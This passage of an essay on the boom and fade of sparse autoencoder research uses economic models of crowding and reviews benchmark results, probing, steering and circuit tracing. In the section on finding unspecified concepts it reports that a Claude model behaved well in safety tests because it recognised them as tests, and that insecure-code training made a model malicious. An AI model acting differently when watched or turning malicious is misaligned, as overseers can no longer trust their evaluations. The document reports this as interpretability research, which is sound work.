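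- Depletion is a loss of value because people have already made the easier discoveries, and it pushes φ below 0. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, compares it to a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. Other economists call it "fishing out". If φ is −0.5, a fourfold rise in the stock of ideas halves what each researcher finds, and the loss remains even if most of the researchers leave.
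- Dilution is a fall in q because less experienced authors have joined. Able authors can still find as much as before.
- Disappointment means that the papers reveal the method to be worth less than people hoped. In the formula, χ was lower all along. Nobody has used anything up, and the early projects were also worth less than they seemed.

Each researcher's output halves in both the duplication example and the depletion example. It would also halve if average ability halved and λ were 1. Somebody who saw only the yearly average could not tell which of the three had happened.

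### How easy entry can use up a research line

Suppose a research line contains 100 possible discoveries, each worth 1. Each project finds about two of them at random, whether or not somebody else has found them already. The total value of N projects is then about

100(1 − e^(−N/50))

The authors share this value equally, and each also gets a career benefit of 0.5 from having a paper. People keep joining until the gain from one more project falls to its cost.

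If a project costs 1.5, about 80 people join. Together they make about 80 discoveries, so each person gets 1.0 in discoveries and 0.5 in career benefit, which just covers the cost. But the last project adds only 0.41 discoveries to the total, because about four-fifths of what it finds is already in someone else's paper.

Now suppose free tools cut the cost of a project to 1.0. About 196 people join and make about 98 discoveries, so each author gets 0.5 in discoveries and 0.5 in career benefit. The last project adds about 0.04 discoveries. The 116 extra projects cost 116 in total and add only 18 discoveries. Easy entry has now saturated the line. The easy-entry and exhaustion readings of the SAE wave could therefore both be true, in that order.

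The example also shows that projects can duplicate each other heavily before a research line is exhausted. After 80 projects, half of the 160 finds are repeats, but 20 discoveries remain, and a researcher who knew where to look would still find two with one project. After 196 projects, three-quarters of the finds are repeats and only two discoveries remain, so one more project by such a researcher could find both. If nobody had repeated anyone else's work, 50 projects would have found all 100.

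Removing the career benefits would reduce entry as much as raising the cost from 1.0 to 1.5. In either case, only about 80 people would join. Employers could therefore undo the crowding by no longer rewarding routine papers, without making the tools more expensive.

Lower project costs could have made everyone better off. If career benefits count as a real gain, the best number of projects rises from about 35 at the higher cost to about 69 at the lower one, and the surplus of benefits over costs at that number rises from about 15 to 40. With free entry, the surplus is zero at either cost because people keep joining until it is gone.

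### How weaker papers can leave a line intact

Suppose the authors in a research line don't reduce what others can find. Forty authors each write a paper, and the papers have an average value of 1.0. When the tools become free, 160 less experienced authors each add a paper, with an average value of 0.2. The average across all papers falls to 0.36, but the first forty authors find as much as before, and the total value rises from 40 to 72.

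| | Free entry at cost 1.5 | Free entry at cost 1.0 | Before dilution | After dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 80 | 196 | 40 | 200 |
| Total value | 80 | 98 | 40 | 72 |
| Average value per paper | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.36 |
| Value of one more project by an original author | 0.40 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The two fields look alike from outside, because each ends up with about 200 papers and average quality has fallen by half or more in both. The diluted field has the lower average, so a funder who judged by average quality would abandon the better field.

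Ten more projects in the saturated field would add less than 0.4 in total, even if excellent researchers ran them. In the diluted field, ten more projects by the original authors would add 10, and ten by randomly chosen authors would add 3.6. The right response to dilution is to choose projects more carefully.

Choosing more carefully doesn't have to mean excluding newcomers. An average of 0.2 could come from 16 newcomers whose papers are worth 1.1 and 144 whose papers are worth 0.1. A funder who supported only the original forty would miss the 16 newcomers whose papers are slightly better than those of the forty.

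Dilution can be large. In a draft of the same paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) report that the share of the US workforce doing research has tripled since the 1960s, mainly because many more people go to college. They estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by about 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017. Part of their evidence is that people who leave research for other graduate jobs earn less than those who stay, which suggests that marginal researchers are less able than average. Pay is an imperfect measure of ability, but test scores also suggest a decline. Between two generations of young Americans, scores on a military aptitude test fell and became more spread out among those who became scientists and engineers, but not among other workers.

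Mistaking dilution for depletion makes the future look worse than it is, because depletion continues for as long as people keep making discoveries, while dilution stops getting worse once the share of people doing research stops rising. When Ekerdt and Wu separated the two, the long-run growth rate predicted by a broad class of economic models became 1.85 times as high.

A field with many beginners isn't necessarily diluted. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, an analysis of 1.5 million preprints, found that small teams of early-career researchers are typical of a field's early stages. Beginners were also common in SAE research from the start, and several people who built its tools were trainees.

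### Does free entry usually attract too many people?

In the free-entry example, more people join than would be best for the field. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, explain why this is common in markets where each firm must pay a fixed cost to enter. A new firm takes some of its sales from existing firms, and this transfer adds to its income without benefiting society. In one of their examples, seven firms enter when three would be best, and 26 enter when eight would be best. A new author likewise gains from credit that would otherwise have gone to others.

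The number of excess firms can grow without limit as the cost of entry approaches zero. Mankiw and Whinston add that the harm then disappears, provided that competition between many firms pushes prices down. Research has no obvious equivalent of falling prices, so their example of a cartel is a closer match. The cartel's members share a fixed total profit, and new firms keep joining until they have spent all of it on set-up costs. As the cost of joining becomes small, society loses half of what the market could have been worth.

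Other results weaken the case for discouraging entry. Mankiw and Whinston show that too few firms may enter when customers value variety, because a new firm gets only part of the benefit of offering something different. An SAE paper on a new kind of model or data may add variety, but a third paper on the same latents adds none. The standard proof that too many firms enter also assumes that all firms are identical. *Free Entry and Welfare with Different Firms* (Galera, Rodríguez-Tejedo and Molero) gives an example in which firms differ and too few enter, so the standard result may not hold for newcomers of very different ability.

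Jones and Williams weigh duplication against the benefits that inventors create for other people. In their model of the US economy, companies typically do too little research and development, mainly because inventors capture only part of the value of what they invent. The exceptions require both extremely strong duplication and very high interest rates. The free-entry example leaves out the value that goes to other people. If readers and later researchers gained enough to make each discovery worth five times what its author receives, the 80th project would be well worth its cost of 1.5, since it would add about 2.0 in discoveries and 0.5 in career benefit. The 196th would still not be worth its cost of 1.0, even with the career benefit, because it would add only about 0.2 in discoveries.

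These models assume that newcomers come from outside the field. For SAEs, free tools are at least as likely to have drawn in people who would otherwise have studied language models in another way. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, analyse this kind of choice by holding the total number of researchers fixed. They find that too many choose "hot" problems, which include easy and cheap problems as well as valuable ones.

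Suppose one researcher has a 3/8 chance of solving a problem and two working on it have a 1/2 chance between them, as in one of Hopenhayn and Squintani's examples. Suppose also that a popular problem is worth 3 and a neglected one is worth 1.5. If somebody is already working on the popular problem, a second researcher who joins adds only 0.375 to the expected total but gets half the expected reward, or 0.75. Working on the neglected problem would add 0.5625 to the total, but the researcher's expected reward would also be only 0.5625. So both choose the popular problem, and together they produce 1.5 on average instead of about 1.69.

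In a simple version of their model with many problems, Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that the best allocation of researchers could be worth up to about 20 per cent more than the one researchers choose for themselves. The loss can be larger when researchers move on to new problems after solving old ones. An unsolved problem will still be there next year, so researchers have less reason to hurry than each competitor thinks.

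On this view, the loss from crowding is the work that people didn't do on other questions. A funder can't measure that loss by reading SAE papers. Marginal Revolution (2017) quotes an abstract by Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus, who also find that firms race toward easy projects. They conclude that a policy can steer research efficiently only if it accounts for inventions that nobody is making. For interpretability, that means estimating what people would have found if they had put the same effort into projects on neurons, probes or model weights.

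### How to tell the four apart

Four measurements would distinguish between the possible explanations much better than counting papers. The table shows the results we would expect if each explanation were the only cause.

| | Duplication | Depletion | Dilution | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later work by the same authors | Recovers if they move to less crowded questions | Gets worse | Stays as good | Stays about the same, but people think less of it |
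| Best papers each year | Stay good, but several say the same thing | Get worse | Stay as good | Look weaker in hindsight, including the early ones |
| Overlap between findings | High, with much left to find | High, with little left to find | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Best result on a fixed task | Improves, with much wasted effort | Improves more and more slowly | Improves at the usual pace | Falls short of simpler methods |

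If people who wrote good SAE papers in 2024 found much less in 2026, dilution by newcomers can't fully explain the decline. Ekerdt and Wu's appendix makes a similar comparison with US patents, grouping inventors by the decade of their first patent and counting citations to patents from the first ten years of each career. After controlling for the year of each patent, they found that inventors who started in the 2010s received about 43 per cent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. The gap barely changed when they also controlled for the type of technology and the number of co-authors. This looks like dilution, but Ekerdt and Wu warn that it could partly reflect inexperience. In any given year, people who started later have had less time to learn, so nobody can fully separate the effects of starting date, calendar year and experience.

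SAE research has the same problem, and some of its best-known researchers have also left for other topics. If the most able authors tend to leave, the later work of those who remain will look worse even if there is as much to find as before. If authors improve with practice, their progress could hide real depletion. Comparing the same person's SAE projects with their other projects from the same year would help, though few people will have enough of both.

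A flood of weak papers lowers the average quality without affecting the best papers, so a test for depletion should compare the best papers from each year. It should use a fixed number, such as the top ten, rather than a fixed share. The top tenth would be four papers in a field of 40 but 20 in a field of 200, so it would include weaker papers as the field grew. More papers also mean more chances of a lucky success, so if the ten best get worse while the total rises fivefold, that is strong evidence of depletion.

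Citations are a poor way to choose the best papers in a crowded field. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field produced about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it produced 100,000. In large fields, the list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year.

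Chu and Evans suggest that readers with too much to read may judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, which encourages authors to stay close to those papers. They also suggest that new ideas may arrive too fast for any of them to hold people's attention long enough to spread. They compare this to a sandpile. If the grains fall slowly, one grain can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall quickly, small slides interrupt one another. Either process could slow a field's progress while good ideas remain in papers that few people have noticed.

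Chu and Evans also measured how often a paper is disruptive, meaning that later authors tend to cite it without citing the work it built on. Their model predicts that 49 per cent of papers are disruptive in a field that publishes 1,000 a year, and 13 per cent in one that publishes 100,000. But size may not be the cause. *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* discusses the possibility that young fields explore widely, settle on a few productive ideas, and then grow because those ideas work. Chu and Evans found that size had an effect beyond that of time, but say that their analysis can't rule out other causes.

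SAE research by itself is nearer the small end of their scale, judging by the survey counts given earlier. But SAE papers compete for attention within machine learning, a much larger field. Experts rating papers without seeing author names or citation counts would give a fairer picture of the best work.

The overlap between independent teams' findings can be used to estimate how many findings remain. Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate how many fish a pond holds, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose two teams search independently, each reports 40 findings, and 20 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 40 / 20, or 80 findings, of which the teams have made 60. If 38 appear on both lists, the estimate is about 42, and the teams have already made 42, so there is probably little left to find.

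The estimate assumes that the teams search independently. If they share a dictionary, they also share its gaps, so the pool will look smaller than it is. Even teams with separate tools can follow the same idea, as the first two SAE teams did in autumn 2023. High overlap is better evidence of depletion when the teams use different dictionaries and methods.

A related approach is to measure what each new entrant adds. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* used data from 135 US cities and their surroundings to estimate how listening changes with the number of stations. If a new station only takes listeners from the others, total listening stays the same. Researchers could similarly count the distinct findings in the SAE literature after each hundred papers, although deciding when two findings are the same would take careful judgement.

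**Tracking a fixed task.** Authors can always report progress by choosing an easier question, so it helps to hold the question constant. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) does this with Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If the average ability of chip researchers fell by half, as Ekerdt and Wu estimate for US researchers in general, effective effort would still have risen about ninefold, and dilution would explain only part of the decline in research productivity.

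How sharp the decline looks also depends on what counts as equal progress. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s. The next doubling therefore adds about 32 million times as much density as the first did, so it is not surprising that more people are needed to achieve it.

The same ambiguity affects SAE benchmarks. In the synthetic experiment described earlier, Claude raised a score from 0.88 to 0.95, and then to 0.97. The slowdown looks sharp when measured in points, because the second gain was less than a third as large as the first. It is much milder when measured against the remaining shortfall from a perfect score, of which the first gain removed 58 per cent and the second 40 per cent. Anyone who uses this test should choose the measure before looking at the results.

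A fixed task is also the best way to tell whether a method has fallen short of expectations, provided that researchers test a simpler method on it too. SAEs could improve every year at detecting harmful requests and still never match a linear probe. That wouldn't show that researchers had run out of good ideas about SAEs, since the method may never have suited the task. It also wouldn't show that SAEs are useless for exploring a model.

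A disappointing result can be very valuable, even though it lowers people's opinion of the whole research line. Suppose the line in the free-entry example contained discoveries worth 30, but everybody believed the total was 100. At a cost of 1.0, about 196 people would join, compared with about 19 if they knew the true value. One early paper that convinced everybody of the true value could therefore free about 177 people to work on something else.

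### Can a research line refill?

The free-entry example assumes a fixed pool of 100 discoveries, an assumption many economists would reject. Jones points out that there are about 10¹⁸ ways to put twenty objects in order. A person trying one every second since the universe began would have tried less than a fifth of them. If new ideas are combinations of old ones, researchers are unlikely ever to run out of things to try.

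Researchers could still run out of things worth trying. Fifty language models, thirty layers, ten SAE designs and a hundred datasets allow 1.5 million different papers, but few readers need most of them. Jones reports that the economist George Akerlof responded to a similar calculation by wondering how many of the combinations were like chicken ice cream, which can be made but which few people would want.

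A stronger objection is that tools and earlier discoveries can add worthwhile questions. In the growth formula, φ measures the net effect of past discoveries, which use up the easy ideas but also help people find new ones. If the second effect is larger, φ is above zero and research becomes easier over time, which Jones calls "standing on shoulders". Suppose somebody invents a tool after 196 projects that opens up another 100 discoveries. The next project to use it would add about 2 discoveries, compared with 0.04 just before the invention. Crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on two models at once, let researchers ask how further training changes a model, a question that an ordinary SAE could not easily address.

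This possibility makes it risky to declare any research line finished, but researchers in almost any line could cite it to ask for more money. If a new tool has made more discoveries possible, it should soon produce better results on tasks where progress had stalled, and its first users should find things that earlier methods missed. If it leads only to more papers on the same models and concepts, it has made entry easier again without giving newcomers much more to find.

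Some repetition is also useful. The free-entry example assigns no value to repeat discoveries, but independent confirmation matters in a field where labels can be wrong and a single training run can give misleading results. After 80 projects, authors have found each possible discovery 1.6 times on average, which may be about right for checking. After 196 projects, the average is nearly four, and most of the later repeats add little confidence.

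## What did the many SAE papers find?

When researchers already knew which concept they wanted, SAEs usually did worse than simpler methods. They did better at finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. Much of the work on SAE design raised scores that turned out to mean little, though some of it fixed real faults. This record makes it more likely that SAEs disappointed researchers than that researchers ran out of things to discover, because SAEs were weak at some jobs from the start, while other jobs still seem to offer plenty to find.

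### Three kinds of incremental paper

In September 2025 Nanda wrote that the field was at the tail end of a "fad" of incremental SAE research. By this Nanda meant a line of work that is very popular for a year or so, makes some progress, runs into many limitations and then loses its following. The criticism covered three kinds of paper, including some that Nanda co-wrote.

- Small changes to the design. BatchTopK, which Nanda co-invented, changes TopK by sharing the budget of active latents across a batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more of them than a simple one. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK. Its results were mixed against JumpReLU, a design in which each latent has its own learned threshold.
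- First applications to a new kind of model. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) took SAEs from language models to chess programs, and looked for concepts that depend on a sequence of positions as well as on a single one.
- One more task. CLaS-Bench tests whether researchers can make a model answer in a chosen language by editing its activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a score of 84.5 for a simple method that works on the activations directly, and 42.3 for the same method applied through an SAE. The two versions edited different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap.

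Nanda thought such papers had made sense while SAEs still looked as if they might transform the field and people learned something from each new paper. By 2025, Nanda thought that time had passed, and objected to projects with no better motive than "what if we used SAEs for X?" The objection did not apply to work on tracing circuits, methods that differ substantially from ordinary SAEs, or changes aimed at a known conceptual fault. It also did not apply to projects that use an SAE as a tool or a baseline, especially when the researchers don't know what they are looking for.

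The influx of newcomers can't explain these low returns, because experienced researchers had them too. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on SAEs, and Nanda later admitted learning little in the first half of that year, when the team was mainly trying to improve reconstruction scores.

The usual sparsity penalty makes an SAE's feature activations too small. Between April and July 2024, DeepMind and OpenAI published three designs that correct this (Gated SAEs, TopK and JumpReLU), so some of the work was duplicated.

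### Detecting a concept that researchers can name

An SAE computes its code from the model's activations, so the code can't contain information that the activations lack. With unlimited data, a good enough classifier should therefore do at least as well on the activations as on the code. An SAE might still help when data are scarce or unreliable, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents has fewer ways to pick up accidental patterns.

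In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE probes improve on standard classifiers applied to a model's activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. They compared choosing from five standard classifiers with choosing from those five plus SAE probes, each time keeping whichever did best on a validation set. If SAEs are useful, adding the probes should improve results on new data.

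With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe scored best on the validation set for 14 of the 113 questions, but adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average performance on new data. The team then cut the training data to as few as two examples, and varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent. SAE probes scored best on up to 40 of the validation sets in these conditions, again with no average gain on new data. In direct comparisons with an ordinary probe, SAE probes did no better when up to half of the training labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test examples were in another language or used altered names.

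Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the same kind of comparison on a single, more practical task, detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts. Some contained a harmful request hidden behind a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get past a model's safeguards. Others combined harmful text with an innocent task, such as counting words. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were absent from the training set.

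An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single latent could not fit the training prompts. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also fell short, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some relevant information. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case the SAE could be working as intended while the probe blends many concepts.

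The DeepMind team said this result alone would not have changed its plans. But other groups had reported similar failures in probing, steering and making models forget dangerous knowledge, while the few clear successes mostly involved simple concepts in contrived settings. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. It therefore gave basic SAE research a lower priority in March 2025, called the field "somewhat over invested", and turned to other topics, including models that reason at length before answering and models deliberately trained to deceive.

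These results are disappointing because SAEs lost to simple methods on fixed tasks. Nothing in the experiments suggests that they would have won if fewer people had studied them first. The negative studies overlap, but this duplication is useful because Smith and colleagues did not consider any single failure strong evidence.

### Steering and the quality of labels

Early steering results were also poor. In AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, a model has to follow an ordinary instruction while including a given concept in its answer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another model scores the answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that leaves out the concept gets 0 however good it is otherwise. Prompting the model to include the concept worked best,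 and fine-tuning also did better than SAEs.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, showed that SAEs could steer much better with different labels. They labeled latents with the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts instead of using the labels on Neuronpedia. For example, a latent active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" would get that label. They also tuned the strength of the intervention separately for each latent. With these changes, steering came close to AxBench's published score for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, although prompting still did better.

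The original test therefore underestimated SAEs, but the new test is easier. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best 50 matches that survived their filters, so they steered towards concepts that had a good latent. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may not find a good latent for it.

Jørgensen and Hansen got this improvement using the Gemma Scope SAEs, which anyone had been able to download for almost two years. Better labels made the same dictionaries more useful, which counts against the idea that researchers had already exhausted them.

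### What did good scores mean?

Many papers on SAE design judged progress by proxies, measures such as reconstruction error that are easy to calculate but have no clear practical value. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs, built with seven recent designs and training methods, on eight measures, including tests of practical uses such as making a model forget something. Gains on the proxies did not reliably bring practical gains, so the better proxy scores reported in earlier papers were weaker evidence of progress than they had seemed.

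Later work raised doubts about the more practical measures too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept some parts of SAEs random during training. If a high score proves that an SAE has learned the model's concepts, these SAEs should have scored much lower than fully trained ones. The table gives some of their results for Gemma 2 2B. The rows come from different SAE designs and sparsity levels, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

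| | Fully trained | Columns kept near random | Columns fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent (chance is 0.5) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The version with columns kept near random did almost as well as a normal SAE, and its automatic labels scored 0.87 against the normal SAE's 0.90. But its columns could still learn a great deal, because each could turn up to about 37 degrees from its random starting direction. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any particular concept. Turning it 37 degrees towards that concept raises the similarity to about 0.6.

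The strictly random versions were clearly worse at reconstruction and at changing facts. The bottom row is the most damaging for the benchmarks, because an SAE with random columns detected concepts as well as a fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, with tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any given concept by chance. They criticize how researchers evaluate SAEs but do not conclude that SAEs have failed.

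They also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, the SAEs accounted for 71 per cent of the variation. Yet three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. The directions the SAEs missed were the rare ones. The rarest were active about once in 300,000 samples, so ignoring one of them adds almost nothing to the average error.

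Recovery also depends heavily on the settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another artificial test in which TopK recovered 98.4 per cent of the directions when k was 20, but only 23.4 per cent when k was 50. Real models may differ from both tests. If real dictionaries have similar gaps, though, researchers have yet to find many of a model's rarer concepts. That would be a weakness of the method, but it would also mean that there is still plenty left to discover.

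The random-weights control described earlier raises similar doubts about automatic labels. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applies it to Pythia models of several sizes. In the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, labels scored about equally well for the trained model and the random copies, although in small models the random copies scored lower. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, a possible sign of more abstract concepts, while latents in the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer. The SAEs had therefore captured an effect of training that the usual label score did not reflect.

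*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examined SAEBench. Two of the benchmark's measures test whether removing a few latents can erase one concept and leave others alone. At some settings, these scores fell as SAEs received more training, so an untrained SAE could appear better than a trained one. The researchers also trained four slightly different versions of one SAE design, three times each. On several measures, a different version scored best in each of the three rounds. Only seven of 34 measures could reliably distinguish differences between the versions from random variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

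Noise like this can steadily produce apparent improvements. Suppose four designs are equally good, and the inventor of one runs each design once on seven unrelated measures. The inventor's design will come top on at least one measure about 87 per cent of the time. An honest author could report that result as progress, and others could build on it. Some of the small advances reported in the SAE literature may therefore be noise.

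### A small change that worked

Matryoshka SAEs are the best evidence that work on SAE design could still be worthwhile. They reduce absorption, in which a general latent for cities can be inactive on "Paris" because a more specific latent activates instead. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activations several times, first with a small part of its dictionary and then with larger parts that include it. The small part has no room for a latent for every city, so a general latent for cities has to stay active on individual cities.

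Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than other designs on the proxy metrics, but Karvonen and colleagues found that they were much better at keeping concepts separate and that this advantage grew with the size of the SAE. Researchers who chose designs by reconstruction alone would have rejected them.

This result is evidence against depletion, because a modest change to the loss brought a large gain after many other changes had brought little. It also suggests a better way to choose projects. The inventors of Matryoshka SAEs started from a specific fault and checked whether they had reduced it. Nanda and the DeepMind team still encouraged this kind of incremental work.

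Part of the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs may need rechecking, because the two measures that failed the audit both test how cleanly an SAE separates concepts. Matryoshka SAEs were also among the three designs that recovered less than a tenth of the directions in Korznikov and colleagues' more realistic artificial test. They seem to have fixed one fault but not the problem of rare concepts.

### Tracing circuits with and without SAEs

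Anthropic's circuits research produced findings about how models work, which are more valuable than higher scores. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers first identify interpretable parts of a model's activity and then work out how these parts interact to produce an answer.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe two examples from a study by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which used close relatives of SAEs. In one, a model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active before the model began the second line. Further experiments that changed the model's activity supported the conclusion that it had chosen the rhyme in advance. In the other, the model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total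 with a separate calculation of the last digit.

Those findings date from March 2025, about a year and a half after the first SAE papers, so not all of the richest discoveries came early. But later researchers may not need SAEs to make more such discoveries. Arora and colleagues built a method for tracing circuits directly from neurons, without training a dictionary. Late-2026 work by Cammarata and by Shone and Dunlap also suggests that neurons are easier to interpret than most people had assumed.

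If neurons work as well as SAE features for tracing circuits, researchers can still learn much about circuits, but SAEs deserve less of the credit. Researchers also wouldn't need to train SAEs for this work, because the model already has neurons. The comparison is still incomplete, because two methods can be equally sparse while one gives explanations that people find much harder to follow. Researchers would need to trace the same circuits with both methods and compare the explanations.

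### Finding concepts that nobody specified

Peng and colleagues explain the mixed record by whether the researcher knows the concept beforehand. In probing and steering, the researcher names a concept and wants to detect or produce it. In discovery, the researcher has a question and is looking for the concept that answers it. SAEs have an advantage in discovery because they supply a long but searchable list of specific candidates. Nanda came to a similar view from the DeepMind team's experience, calling SAEs "pretty great" for suggesting unexpected hypotheses but worse than simple methods for known concepts.

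Movva and colleagues generate hypotheses with SAEs for questions such as what makes people click on headlines. They use a language model to turn each headline into a list of numbers, train an SAE on those lists, and select the latents that best predict clicks. Another model then labels these latents, and each label becomes a hypothesis, for example that readers prefer headlines about protests. In their tests, the method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of word sequences or asking a language model for ideas. Human raters also found the hypotheses more helpful.

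An unreliable latent does less harm here than in detection, because researchers can test a hypothesis without using the SAE again. They mark which headlines fit the hypothesis and compare the clicks. They need fresh data for this, because some of the thousands of latents will by chance seem to predict clicks, as some variables did in the health surveys.

The distinction also helps explain which tools work when researchers examine a model for bad behaviour. Nanda says Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly in safety tests because it recognised them as tests. The researchers knew which concept mattered, so a simple method was enough. They compared the model's activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference. The model then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests.

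SAEs were more useful when researchers didn't know what was causing a model's behavior. For example, training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. Nanda cites work by Wang and colleagues that traced this change to latents associated with film villains, which few people would have thought to train a probe for.

These successes are evidence against depletion, since researchers were still finding new uses for SAEs after the disappointing results on known concepts. But the successes are few, and supporters of SAEs chose the examples. Movva worked on both the headline method and the paper that presents it as a main success. Kantamneni and colleagues also thought that SAEs were good at exposing faults in datasets, until they got the same results with simpler methods. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think the most important problems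 involve known concepts. If so, success at discovery would not justify much more SAE research.

Organisations that build or host SAE tools have kept investing in them, with some exceptions. Anthropic called SAEs a valuable tool when it presented the turn-averaged SAE, a new variant, in June 2026. Neuronpedia (2026) announced in January that it had added Gemma Scope 2. But Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, which launched a public tool for steering with SAEs, has carried a notice since February 2026 that the company has deprecated its SAE demo. These decisions are weak evidence about the science, because a company may withdraw a demo for purely commercial reasons.

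### Could poor benchmarks be hiding progress?

If the benchmarks are this unreliable, SAEs may have improved more than the scores suggest, as the audit of SAEBench warns. For example, AxBench missed much of what SAEs could do with better labels, and the usual label score did not distinguish trained models from untrained ones.

For known concepts, however, poor benchmarks explain only part of SAEs' record. The benchmarks' errors often made SAEs look better than they were. For example, random columns scored as well as trained ones. The harmful-request test measured success on the task itself, so a bad proxy can't explain its result. The audit also found that a test based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 questions was the most reliable measure it examined. On that test, a difference of less than 0.01 between two SAEs can be meaningful.

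Noise also hides small improvements more than large ones. When the audit compared very different SAEs, the various measures produced broadly similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.44, but for closely similar SAEs the correlation was only 0.08. The literature could easily contain small improvements that nobody has noticed, but a design that made SAEs far better at detecting known concepts would probably have been noticed.

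Progress that the audit missed is more plausible in discovery, because none of its six measures covers whether an SAE helped somebody learn something unexpected. Researchers could test this fairly, since they already train models with hidden goals and challenge others to uncover them. They could give some investigators SAEs and others only probes, neurons and the model's own text, then compare how often and how quickly each group finds the hidden goal. An SAE design that helped people find more of these goals would be an improvement, even if its reconstruction score were no better.

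## What did easy entry cost the field, and what did it give back?

SAE papers that added nothing to what was known still took up reviewers' time, often some of a mentor's time, and weeks that their authors could have spent on another question. In return, the field gained trained researchers, some of whom helped show what SAEs could not do, and tools that are now used with other methods. Reviewers' time is the easiest loss to see, but the other work that newcomers gave up could be a much larger one, and very little is known about it.

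### The load on reviewers

In 2026, the chairs of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop read hundreds of abstracts and often still didn't know what an abstract was claiming after three readings. Before sending papers to reviewers, they screened automatically for invented references and for abstracts that Pangram, an AI-text detector, scored as heavily AI-generated. A chair then checked each flagged paper. The chairs rejected 59 of the 801 submissions at this stage, all for incomprehensible abstracts or blatantly invented citations.

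That left 742 papers. If each received three two-hour reviews, reviewers spent six hours per paper, or about 4,500 hours in total, compared with fewer than 900 hours for all 143 submissions in 2024. Someone who prompts an AI agent and submits the result may spend less than six hours producing a paper.

The chairs also ran Pangram on the full text of every paper, closely following a method NeurIPS (2026) described in its account of its position-paper track. Pangram divides a paper into passages of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags a passage if the probability is above 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of passages flagged. More than 90 per cent of the workshop's spotlight papers, its top tier, scored below 25 per cent. High-scoring papers were accepted much less often, and high scores were more common among single-author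 papers and those by people who were first author on several.

High Pangram scores are linked to rejection partly because the chairs used Pangram to choose which abstracts to check. But they rejected only 59 papers that way, so most of the link must come from later decisions. Reviewers may have found the research weak, or they may have marked down solid experiments because they disliked the prose.

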